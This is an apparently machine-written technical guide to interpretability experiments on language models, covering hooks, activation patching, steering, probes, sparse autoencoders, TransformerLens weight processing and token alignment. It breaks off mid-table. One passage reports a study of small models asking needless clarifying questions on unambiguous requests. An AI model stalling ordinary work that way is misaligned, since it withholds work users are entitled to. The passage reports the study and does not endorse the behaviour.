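# Engineering practices for experiments on the internals of language models

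## Reading and changing a model's activations

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. In a language model, these numbers are called activations. Each activation is a vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token of text. An experiment may only record activations, or it may change some of them and measure the effect on the output. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a software framework for such studies in *MURANO* and divide the work into recording, attribution (finding which components are associated with a behaviour) and intervention. They note that attribution without an intervention gives only correlational evidence.

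Researchers do all of this with code they attach to a model somebody else wrote. Much of that code is short, but it is easy to make mistakes that leave the program running and the plots looking reasonable.

### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is much smaller than current models but has the same basic parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that repeat one of two names. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

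A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, the company behind the most common library of open models, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, a width of 768, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The example becomes 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The model receives them as an array of shape (1, 14), for one prompt in the batch and 14 positions.

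Each token number selects a learned vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the position. The result has shape (1, 14, 768). It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the 12 layers then updates the stream twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{j=1}^{12} a_j(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

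Here $a_j$ is the output of attention head $j$. For each position $t$ a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, each 64 numbers wide. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the head's contribution, normalisation aside, as

$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\Big)_i \, v_i\Big) W_O$$

with GPT-2's head width filled in. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones (the rows of $K$), turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, averages the values with those weights, and projects the average back to 768 numbers. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. If the model is to write "Mary" after the final "to", some head must have carried the name there.

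The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and projects back down to 768. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Heads and MLPs read this normalised copy, while the stream itself stays unnormalised. Adding a very large vector to the stream therefore shrinks everything else in the copy that later layers read.

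After the last layer, the model applies one more normalisation, and then the unembedding matrix turns each position's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits. The scores at the last position rank the candidates for the next token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

| Quantity | Shape for the 14-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Token numbers | (1, 14) |
| Residual stream, before and after every layer | (1, 14, 768) |
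| Queries, keys or values in one layer | (1, 12, 14, 64) |
| Attention weights in one layer | (1, 12, 14, 14) |
| Output of the attention heads, or of the MLP | (1, 14, 768) |
| Inside the MLP | (1, 14, 3072) |
| Logits | (1, 14, 50257) |

Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 small does the task with the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

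### A hook in PyTorch

Most open models run in the PyTorch library, which builds a network out of nested modules. A hook is a function that runs when a chosen module computes its output. The code below uses hooks to record the output of one MLP on one prompt, then uses that output to replace the same MLP's output on another prompt.

```python
saved = {}
mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp        # sixth layer; counting starts at 0

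def record(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output.detach().clone()

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    return saved["mlp"]

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(record)
model(source_ids)
handle.remove()

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(replace)
patched_logits = model(destination_ids).logits
handle.remove()
```

The two functions differ in what they return. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that PyTorch calls each hook with the module's current output and, if the hook returns anything other than `None`, uses the returned value from then on. `record` returns nothing, so it leaves the run unchanged. `detach` removes gradient tracking, and `clone` makes a separate copy that later operations cannot overwrite.

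Calling `handle.remove()` is important because a forgotten hook keeps editing every later run in the session. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) includes a demonstration in which the output returns to its original value once the hooks are removed. A hook can also fail to run. PyTorch runs hooks when code calls the module itself, but calling the module's `forward` function directly skips them without an error, according to a comment in the PyTorch source that Gemfury mirrors. During text generation, a hook usually receives only the newest token because the model caches earlier keys and values.

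### Activation patching

The code above performs activation patching, which copies an activation from a source run into a destination run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs. The clean run processes a prompt with a known answer and stores its activations. The corrupted run processes a similar prompt with a different answer. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run.

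Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt, and for the corrupted prompt change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. Both prompts have 14 tokens. Suppose the experimenter patches the residual stream after some middle layer, at the position of the changed name, and gets these (invented) logits:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
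|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12.8 | 15.3 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Patched | 15.1 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

The normalised effect puts the patched run on a scale between the other two:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-2.5)}{3.5 - (-2.5)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75$$

This one vector closes three quarters of the gap. For a patch at the same position before the first layer, we know in advance that the effect has to be 1, because swapping one embedding for the other turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one.

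Scores can go past either end of the scale. A patched difference of 4.1 would score 1.1, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explicitly mentions such scores. The paper's code replaces a zero denominator with 1. It also takes the denominator's absolute value, because a negative denominator on a prompt the model gets wrong would give higher scores to patches that make the answer worse.

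Logits are a better measure than probabilities here because every component adds its output to the residual stream, so its contribution to a logit difference is also roughly additive. This isn't true of probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but warn that it can give a false positive. Using the invented numbers, suppose a patch breaks the model and both names drop to a logit of 9.0. The difference is then 0 and the normalised effect is 2.5 / 6.0, or 0.42, so the broken model appears to have recovered two fifths of the behaviour. Storing the individual logits as well makes this problem easy to detect.

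The direction of copying also changes what the experiment tests. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. If a component works only when it receives signals from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, while corrupting A alone does nothing. The way the prompt is corrupted also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts for GPT-2 XL with random noise instead of a substitute name, the largest patching effect of any MLP was two to five times as large.

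### Steering vectors and probes

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction. A common recipe takes two sets of texts, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{set A}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{set B}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this method to repeat an earlier experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones, then added the result to the residual stream in layers 8 to 14 while the model judged false statements. This closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements; the figure in the original experiment was 0.85. Reproducing such a figure requires the vector, its scale, the layers and the token positions.

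A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that reads a property from a model's activations without changing them. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small models that ask needless clarifying questions. In four of five model families, a probe could detect from the activations that the request was unambiguous, yet changing the activation along that probe's direction had no effect on behaviour. Changing it along the direction of a different probe, trained to predict whether the model was about to ask, turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. The same procedure with random directions changed at most one episode in any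 family.

Their precautions for the probes are worth copying. They retrained the probes on shuffled labels, where accuracy must fall to chance, and put each group of near-identical prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data. They also checked how well a classifier could do from the words of the prompt alone, and this was a strong baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual coordinates of an activation rarely have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It rebuilds an activation $x$ of width $D$ from a few active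 units out of a much larger set of $F$ units, called latents:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has shape $F \times D$ and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has shape $D \times F$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the activity of the latents, so most entries of $f$ are zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for SAEs of up to 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder is error, and substituting $\hat{x}$ for $x$ in a running model introduces that error into the run.

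Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, so it can serve as a steering vector. Templeton and colleagues instead steered by fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value. Preprocessing also differs between SAEs. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding. Templeton and colleagues skip this step, but they rescale the activations before encoding so that their average squared length equals $D$. Code that loads an SAE under the wrong convention still produces $F$ numbers, many of them zero, so the error can be easy to miss.

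### Number formats

Models store activations as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign bit, exponent bits that set the range, and fraction bits that set the precision. PyTorch's *Tensor Attributes* (2026) gives the layouts of the two 16-bit formats. The 32-bit format, fp32, follows the IEEE 754 standard.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
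|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| bf16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |

The gaps between adjacent bf16 values grow with the size of the number. Near 100 the gap is 0.5, so adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 100 leaves it at 100.

### Why mistakes stay silent

Unlike a crash bug, a silent bug produces a wrong result without stopping the program or raising an error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and finds that eight have no general test for correctness, because the right output depends on what the code is meant to do. Correctness is especially hard to test in research code, because the right output is what the experiment is meant to discover.

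Array shapes give little protection against mistakes in hooks. Every layer of GPT-2 small returns an array of the same shape, (1, 14, 768), so a hook placed on layer 6 instead of layer 5 runs without error. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and a plot of patching effects that is off by one layer has the same smooth rise and fall as the correct one. A wrong position index still returns 768 numbers. PyTorch also expands a smaller array to fit a larger one, so if a hook returns an MLP output saved from one prompt during a run on eight, PyTorch adds that output to all eight residual streams and raises no error.

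Library updates can break an experiment's code. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that, from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Researchers usually unpacked the tuple with `output[0]`, but on a tensor that expression selects the first prompt in the batch.

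Ordinary software tests can catch only some of these errors. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks PyTorch models before training, was of limited use on a public collection of 28 reproduced problems. Thirteen raised an exception anyway, six were questions rather than bugs, and the tool could detect only three of the nine silent bugs. Most of the other silent bugs were in code around the model, which makes up almost all of an interpretability experiment.

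Zavattari and colleagues list five bugs from their own project, two of which show how much depends on having the right check. In one, their port of the model OLMo-3 left an attention weight unfilled. The model still produced activations that could be probed and patched, but a test showed that the activations were identical to the last bit for different prompts, when they should have differed. In the other, their library preprocessed the model's weights in a way that changed the values in the residual stream, but the SAE they used had been trained on the raw values. The reconstruction error was alarmingly high at 8.65, and it was still 8.58 after the fix. The error measure was unsuitable for their nearly identical pairs of prompts, so it could not be used to distinguish the broken set-up from the working one. They found the mismatch by reading the code and never measured its effect on the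 downstream analysis.

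## TransformerLens and the choice between rebuilding and wrapping a model

Zavattari and colleagues lost time to a library that changed a model's weights while loading it. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability experiments, did this by default until April 2026. Its old loader, `HookedTransformer`, copied the weights of a Hugging Face model into the library's own transformer implementation, changed some of them, and ran that implementation instead of the original model. Every supported architecture used the same implementation, so a researcher could write a hook for GPT-2 and reuse it on Llama.

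Version 3.0 reversed the design. The new loader, `TransformerBridge`, keeps Hugging Face's model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter, code that maps the model's own modules onto a common set of parts (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation). According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the design changed because each new architecture took a lot of work to fit into the shared implementation, any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. At version 2.0 the library covered roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 shipped with 48 architectures, which cover 9,000 models because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture. The project publishes a table of the models it has verified end to end, which is worth checking before starting on an unfamiliar model.

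### The case for rebuilding

The original code often doesn't compute the quantity an experiment needs. The previous section's formula for a GPT-2 layer adds up 12 head outputs, $a_1$ to $a_{12}$, but Hugging Face's GPT-2 never computes those vectors separately. It joins the heads' averages, 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single output matrix, which gives only the sum. It also computes queries, keys and values together in one projection that outputs 2,304 numbers. A module hook can record only a module's inputs and outputs, so an experimenter who wants one head has to split the matrices by hand.

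A rebuilt model can compute each of these separately and put a hook on it. It can also give the queries, keys and values their own copies of the residual stream, so an experimenter can patch the queries' input without changing the keys' input. In many newer models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Version 2.6 of the library added an option to undo this grouping, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Such an option is easy to add when the library has its own attention code.

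Rebuilding also lets the researcher read the whole computation in one place, and a new Hugging Face release cannot change it. For example, the changed return type that broke hooks on Qwen and Llama layers could not have affected a rebuilt model.

Rebuilding a model makes it slower to load. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed four libraries on the same machine in *NNsight and NDIF*. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, probably because it converts the weights, while the other three took 4.5 to 6.0 seconds. Activation patching on that model took about a third of a second in all four. On GPT-2 XL, though, patching took nearly three times as long in TransformerLens as in the others.

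### The case for wrapping

Wrapping a model lets researchers study the same network that other people use. If a rebuilt model has a slightly wrong normalisation constant, every experiment on it measures a slightly different network, and the plots won't show the error. The bridge doesn't change the weights by default, so its activations should match those that other Hugging Face users collect, including people who train SAEs.

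A wrapped model still runs some of the library's own code, which can go wrong in much the same ways as a rebuilt model. To expose attention weights, the bridge has to use "eager" attention, the plain implementation that builds the full matrix of weights, because faster implementations never store that matrix. It also splits fused projections and applies attention patterns through its own hooks.

Upstream changes can also affect wrapped models. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes a patch for a fault in Hugging Face's code, with a note that the project can delete it once Hugging Face merges a fix. Maintainers have to track such faults and fixes for 48 architectures.

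Uniform hook names can also be misleading. OLMo 2 normalises in a different place from GPT-2, so some of the old hook names refer to a different quantity there. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 compress their keys and values together, and the bridge has no separate query, key and value inputs for them. Names can be ambiguous even for ordinary models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the new name for two old hooks, `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. In GPT-2, the first is what attention adds to the residual stream, and the second is the stream after that addition. They have the same shape but differ by the block's input. A researcher can find out which one a given version returns by subtracting the block's input from the recorded value and comparing the result with the attention module's output.

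Wrapping looks like the better default for new work, mainly because mismatches between a rebuilt model and the original are hard to notice. Old projects have some time to move, because Larson intends to keep `HookedTransformer` working throughout version 3 and remove it in the next major version.

### Ordinary code inside the forward pass

The library nnsight also runs the original model, but it has no fixed menu of hook points. The user writes ordinary Python in a block, and nnsight runs that code in step with the model. The following code does the same kind of patch as the hook example in the previous section, but only at the last token and with both prompts in a single run:

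```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)

    with tracer.invoke(source_prompt):
        saved = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1, :]
        barrier()

    with tracer.invoke(destination_prompt):
        barrier()
        model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output[:, -1, :] = saved
        patched_logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

According to a guide that NNsight's developers wrote for AI coding agents, the library extracts the block's code, compiles it and runs each `invoke` in its own worker thread, instead of letting Python run the block normally. When the code reads `.output`, its thread waits until the model reaches that module, and a PyTorch hook then passes it the actual tensor. Assigning to `.output` puts a new value into the run. The barrier is necessary because both prompts use the same module. Without it, the second thread would try to use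 `saved` before the first had filled it.

The model computes each value only once, so the code within one `invoke` has to request modules in the order they run. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 causes an error or a deadlock. Saving an activation without `clone` and then editing it in place raises no error, but the edit appears to have done nothing.

As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, nnsight's first design recorded the block as a graph of operations and executed the graph only after the block had ended. This let users send an experiment to a shared server that already had a large model in memory, but their code could not branch on a value inside the block. The current version allows this with a normal `if` statement and still supports remote execution.

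nnsight's `.source` gives access to values inside a module by rewriting the module's forward method so that the output of each function call can be read and replaced. This makes the attention weights accessible without rebuilding the model. The names come from Hugging Face's source code, for instance `attention_interface_0`, and Dumas warns that such access may break with a new release. Module paths also differ between models, with layers under `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so Dumas built nnterp to provide uniform names on top of nnsight. Return types can also change. The guide indexes a GPT-2 block's output as a tuple, while nnsight's package page from November 2026 describes it as a plain tensor.

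### Folding normalisation weights into the next layer

The weight changes in the old loader are still available in version 3, and a lot of published code depends on them. Treat an activation as a row vector, so that a linear layer computes $xW + b$. Layer normalisation is then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = n(x) \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad n(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

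where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In GPT-2 a linear layer always follows, so

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + b = n(x)\,\underbrace{\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\,W}_{W'} + \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b'}$$

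The loader computes $W'$ and $b'$ once and reduces the normalisation to $n(x)$. Apart from rounding, the queries, keys, values, MLP activations, residual stream and logits stay the same. The only recorded value that changes is the output of the normalisation, which is now $n(x)$ instead of $\mathrm{LN}(x)$.

Folding simplifies analyses such as measuring how much each head contributed to the score of "Mary" over "John". With folded weights, the relevant direction in the stream is the difference between two columns of the unembedding matrix. With raw weights, the same calculation leaves out $\gamma$ and gives wrong contributions, so TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for this analysis. Multiplying by $\gamma$ by hand also works. Folding can also cause $\gamma$ to be counted twice. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a tool that decodes a model's intermediate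 layers into predictions, switches folding off when it loads GPT-2 because the tool applies the final normalisation itself.

### Centring the weights

Adding the same number to every coordinate of $x$ raises the mean by that number, and $n(x)$ subtracts the mean. So for any $c$,

$$n(x + c\mathbf{1}) = n(x)$$

No component of GPT-2 can read the part of the stream that lies along $\mathbf{1}$, because each reads through a normalisation that removes it. The loader stops the model from writing that part by subtracting the mean from each row of every matrix that writes to the stream, and from the biases and embeddings. A component that used to write $o$ now writes $o - \bar{o}\mathbf{1}$.

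The stream is the sum of these writes, so it changes from $x$ to $x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}$. The first layer reads the same normalised values as before and writes the same output minus its mean. The same holds for each later layer, up to the logits, so the predictions are identical, but the recorded residual stream differs at every layer. *further comments*, the project's own derivation of these steps, expresses doubt that removing this dimension is useful: "I'm not convinced it is."

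Centring the unembedding is simpler. If $u_t$ is the column for token $t$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average column, the new score is

$$x \cdot (u_t - \bar{u}) = \ell_t - x \cdot \bar{u}$$

Every token's logit $\ell_t$ falls by the same amount, so probabilities and logit differences don't change. Individual logits are comparable between two runs only if both runs used the same convention.

The loader also moves the value biases. Each head adds a constant bias to its values, and because attention weights sum to 1, averaging leaves the constant intact. The loader sets these biases to zero and adds their combined effect to the bias of the whole attention layer:

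$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_{h} b_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

| Change at loading | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, logits | Output of each normalisation |
| Centre writing weights | Normalised stream, logits | Residual stream, outputs of heads and MLPs |
| Centre unembedding | Probabilities, logit differences | Individual logits |
| Fold value biases | Total output of attention | Values and output of each head |

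### When an SAE or steering vector stops working

These changes preserve the predictions of an undisturbed model, but an intervention can affect the raw and processed models differently. For example, setting one head's output to zero in the raw model also removes the head's constant $b_V^h W_O^h$. In the processed model, that constant is in the layer's bias, so the same code leaves it in place. Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts avoids the problem. The layer's total is then the same in both models, because the constant is included in the head's average in the raw model and in the layer's bias in the processed one.

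Now take an SAE trained on the raw residual stream and run on the centred one. Before the ReLU, latent $j$ computes $w_j \cdot x + b_j$. On the centred stream it computes

$$w_j \cdot x + b_j - \bar{x} \sum_i w_{ji}$$

If the mean is 0.5 and a latent's encoder weights sum to 4, for example, subtracting the mean lowers the latent's pre-activation by 2, so a latent that should have had an activation of 1.5 is off. Another latent, whose weights sum to −4, gains 2 and may activate when it shouldn't. A probe's output shifts in the same way. The damage depends on the means and the sums, and it needs to be measured because it could be negligible for one SAE and severe for another. If the raw activations are still available, the error is easy to fix by encoding those instead.

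Steering vectors are more robust than SAEs here. Centring does no harm to a vector added to the residual stream of a model with layer normalisation, because the two versions of the vector differ only along $\mathbf{1}$, and layer normalisation removes that component before each later layer. A vector added to the normalised activations, however, needs rescaling, because adding $v$ to $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ in the raw model has the same effect as adding $v/\gamma$ to $n(x)$ in the folded one. Where a coordinate of $\gamma$ is 0.2, an unscaled vector from the raw model has a fifth of its intended effect in the folded model. The same mismatch affects transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, if they were trained on the MLP's normalised input.

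In version 3, `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` applies all four changes, while passing `no_processing=True` restores the old hook names but leaves the weights raw. The processing overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model. Anyone who publishes an SAE or a vector should state which convention it uses.

### Why RMSNorm rules out centring

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and most other recent open models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and never subtracts the mean:

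$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

Consider a stream of only four coordinates, $x = (3, 1, 2, 6)$, with mean 3. Centring turns it into $(0, -2, -1, 3)$. Leaving out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$, the two kinds of normalisation give:

| | Original stream | Centred stream |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | (0, −1.07, −0.53, 1.60) | (0, −1.07, −0.53, 1.60) |
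| RMSNorm | (0.85, 0.28, 0.57, 1.70) | (0, −1.07, −0.53, 1.60) |

With RMSNorm, removing the mean changes the model, because later layers can use the mean and it also affects the divisor. Folding $\gamma$ is still valid because it only regroups a multiplication. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, folding is allowed for RMSNorm, but the bias folding and centring that normally accompany it should be disabled.

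Centring the unembedding usually leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged, but some Gemma models are an exception. They pass their logits through a soft cap, which squeezes large values with a tanh function. The tanh comes after the unembedding, so subtracting a constant from every logit beforehand changes the differences between the capped logits.

### Common mismatches with the original model

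TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the faults that most often make an adapted model's results differ from those of the Hugging Face version. Rebuilt models can have the same faults, and a casual test can miss several of them.

At the top of the list are rotary position embeddings. These encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key. At position $t$, pair $i$ turns by the angle

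$$t \cdot B^{-2i/d}$$

where $d$ is the head's width and $B$ is a setting of the model, the base. With a width of 128, pair 32 turns by 1 radian over 100 tokens if the base is 10,000, and by only 0.14 radians if it is 500,000. The wrong base gives matching queries, keys and values in the first layer (the hooks record them before the rotation) but wrong logits. A prompt of one token cannot reveal the error. At position 0 every angle is zero, and with a single key the attention weight is 1 whatever the query is.

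Code for grouped-query attention can pair query heads with the wrong key-value heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so query heads 0 to 3 all use key-value head 0. The code has to repeat each key-value head four times in a row. If it instead repeats the whole list of eight four times, query head 1 gets key-value head 1 instead of head 0. Every array still has the right shape, and the mismatch first appears in the attention output.

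Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the model's width, which is 48 for a width of 2,304. If an adapter omits this, the first layer's normalised input looks almost right, because RMSNorm divides the scale out. But the embedding is 48 times too small compared with everything that later components add to it. Hugging Face's Gemma code already does the scaling inside its embedding module, so an adapter can also get this wrong by scaling a second time. Gemma's RMSNorm also stores its scale as an offset from 1, so code that uses the stored number directly applies a scale that is too small by 1 in every coordinate.

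A test based on generated text can fail to detect a missing soft cap. A final soft cap of 30 replaces each logit $\ell$ with $30 \tanh(\ell/30)$, so logits of 40 and 30 become 26.1 and 22.8, and their difference shrinks from 10 to about 3.3. The cap doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a model that always picks the top token would pick the same next token with or without it. But the logit difference in this example would be about three times too large without the cap. Some models also cap the attention scores. Without that cap, attention can collapse onto a single token.

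The last of these, a wrong $\epsilon$, usually has little effect. Llama's code stores the constant as `variance_epsilon` and most other models store it as `eps`, so an adapter can easily look up the wrong name. Using 0.00001 instead of 0.000001 changes the result by a few parts per million if the mean square of the activations is 1, but by 4% if it is 0.0001, as it can be for small embeddings.

### Finding the first layer that differs

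One can find such a fault by running both models on the same tokens and comparing their activations from the first layer to the last. Both should use fp32 and eager attention, with dropout off and the weights unprocessed. A good first test is a single token, followed by 5 to 10 tokens and then a longer prompt.

```python
hf_states = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)

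for i in range(n_layers):
    diff = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_in"] - hf_states[i]
    print(i, diff.abs().max().item())
```

The loop compares the input of each block. Comparing outputs would show a false mismatch at the last block, because the last entry in Hugging Face's list comes after the final normalisation. If the printed difference is about 0.000002 up to and including block 6 and 0.04 at block 7, the fault is in block 6, because its output is the input of block 7.

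The researcher then makes the same comparison inside that block, checking the normalised input, the queries, keys and values, the attention output and the MLP output. Hugging Face's model does not return most of these, so capturing them requires PyTorch hooks on its modules. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output is wrong, that suggests a problem with the rotary settings or the grouping of heads.

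After the first faulty block, every later block's outputs will also differ from those of Hugging Face's model, because its input is already wrong. To test whether a later block has its own fault, one can use activation patching to replace that block's input with the correct activation from Hugging Face's model, then compare again.

In the TransformerLens project's experience, two correct fp32 runs with eager attention usually differ by less than 0.00005 in any logit, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. Rerunning both models in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding is the cause. Once the raw models agree, the researcher can switch on the weight changes one at a time. If the predictions shift, the most recent weight change caused it.

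Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. A tiny difference in the scores used to choose experts can select a different one and change the output by much more than rounding would. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the logits. If only a few tokens disagree badly, it makes sense to compare which experts were chosen in the two implementations before looking for a bug in the adapter.

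## Aligning tokens across a batch in the indirect object experiment

Even if an adapted model matches the original at every layer, an experimenter can still read its activations at the wrong token. Experiments usually run many prompts together as one array and select activations by their index along the token axis, so an index has to refer to the same thing in every prompt. In the experiment with Mary and John, known as indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues designed the prompts to meet this requirement.

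### Templates and one-token names

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues labelled "Mary" IO (the indirect object), the two mentions of "John" S1 and S2 (the subject), and the final "to" END. The attention heads they found act at particular token positions, with some detecting at S2 that a name has occurred before and others copying "Mary" to the output at END.

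"Interpretability in the Wild" uses sentences generated from 15 templates, filled in with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each of these words is a single token for GPT-2, so S2 is at index 9 in every sentence with the same template as the one above, and `resid[:, 9]` selects the residual stream at S2 for the whole batch.

Matching tokens by index works only within one template. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the second "John" (S2) is at index 10 and the full stop is at index 9, but another template can have different tokens at those indices. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate average for each template when they replaced a head's output with its average.

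Replacing "John" with a rarer name that the tokeniser splits in two, such as "Mar" and "isol", lengthens the example from 14 tokens to 16 and moves the comma to index 9. S2 now covers indices 10 and 11. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at index 10 contains nothing about how this second mention ends. If the split name is the correct answer, the logits after "to" measure only its first piece, which other names may share. Activation patching by index from a 14-token prompt also fails, because it puts activations on unrelated words.

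Code can count the tokens in each name before the run. The count must include the leading space, because " John" and "John" are different tokens, and must be repeated for every model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. GPT-2 small gets all of them right and Llama-3-8B gets none. Llama's tokeniser splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so the model has probably never seen two two-digit tokens in a row.

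Researchers still build prompts this way. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the format and length of the clean and corrupted prompts the same. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect object task partly because a one-token answer is easy to score. However, the results cover only common names in simple sentences.

### Padding three prompts of different lengths

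An array needs rows of equal length, so the tokeniser fills the shorter prompts with padding tokens. Take these three prompts:

| | Prompt | Tokens | Index of S2 | Index of last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| B | After Mary and John went home, John gave a drink to | 12 | 7 | 11 |
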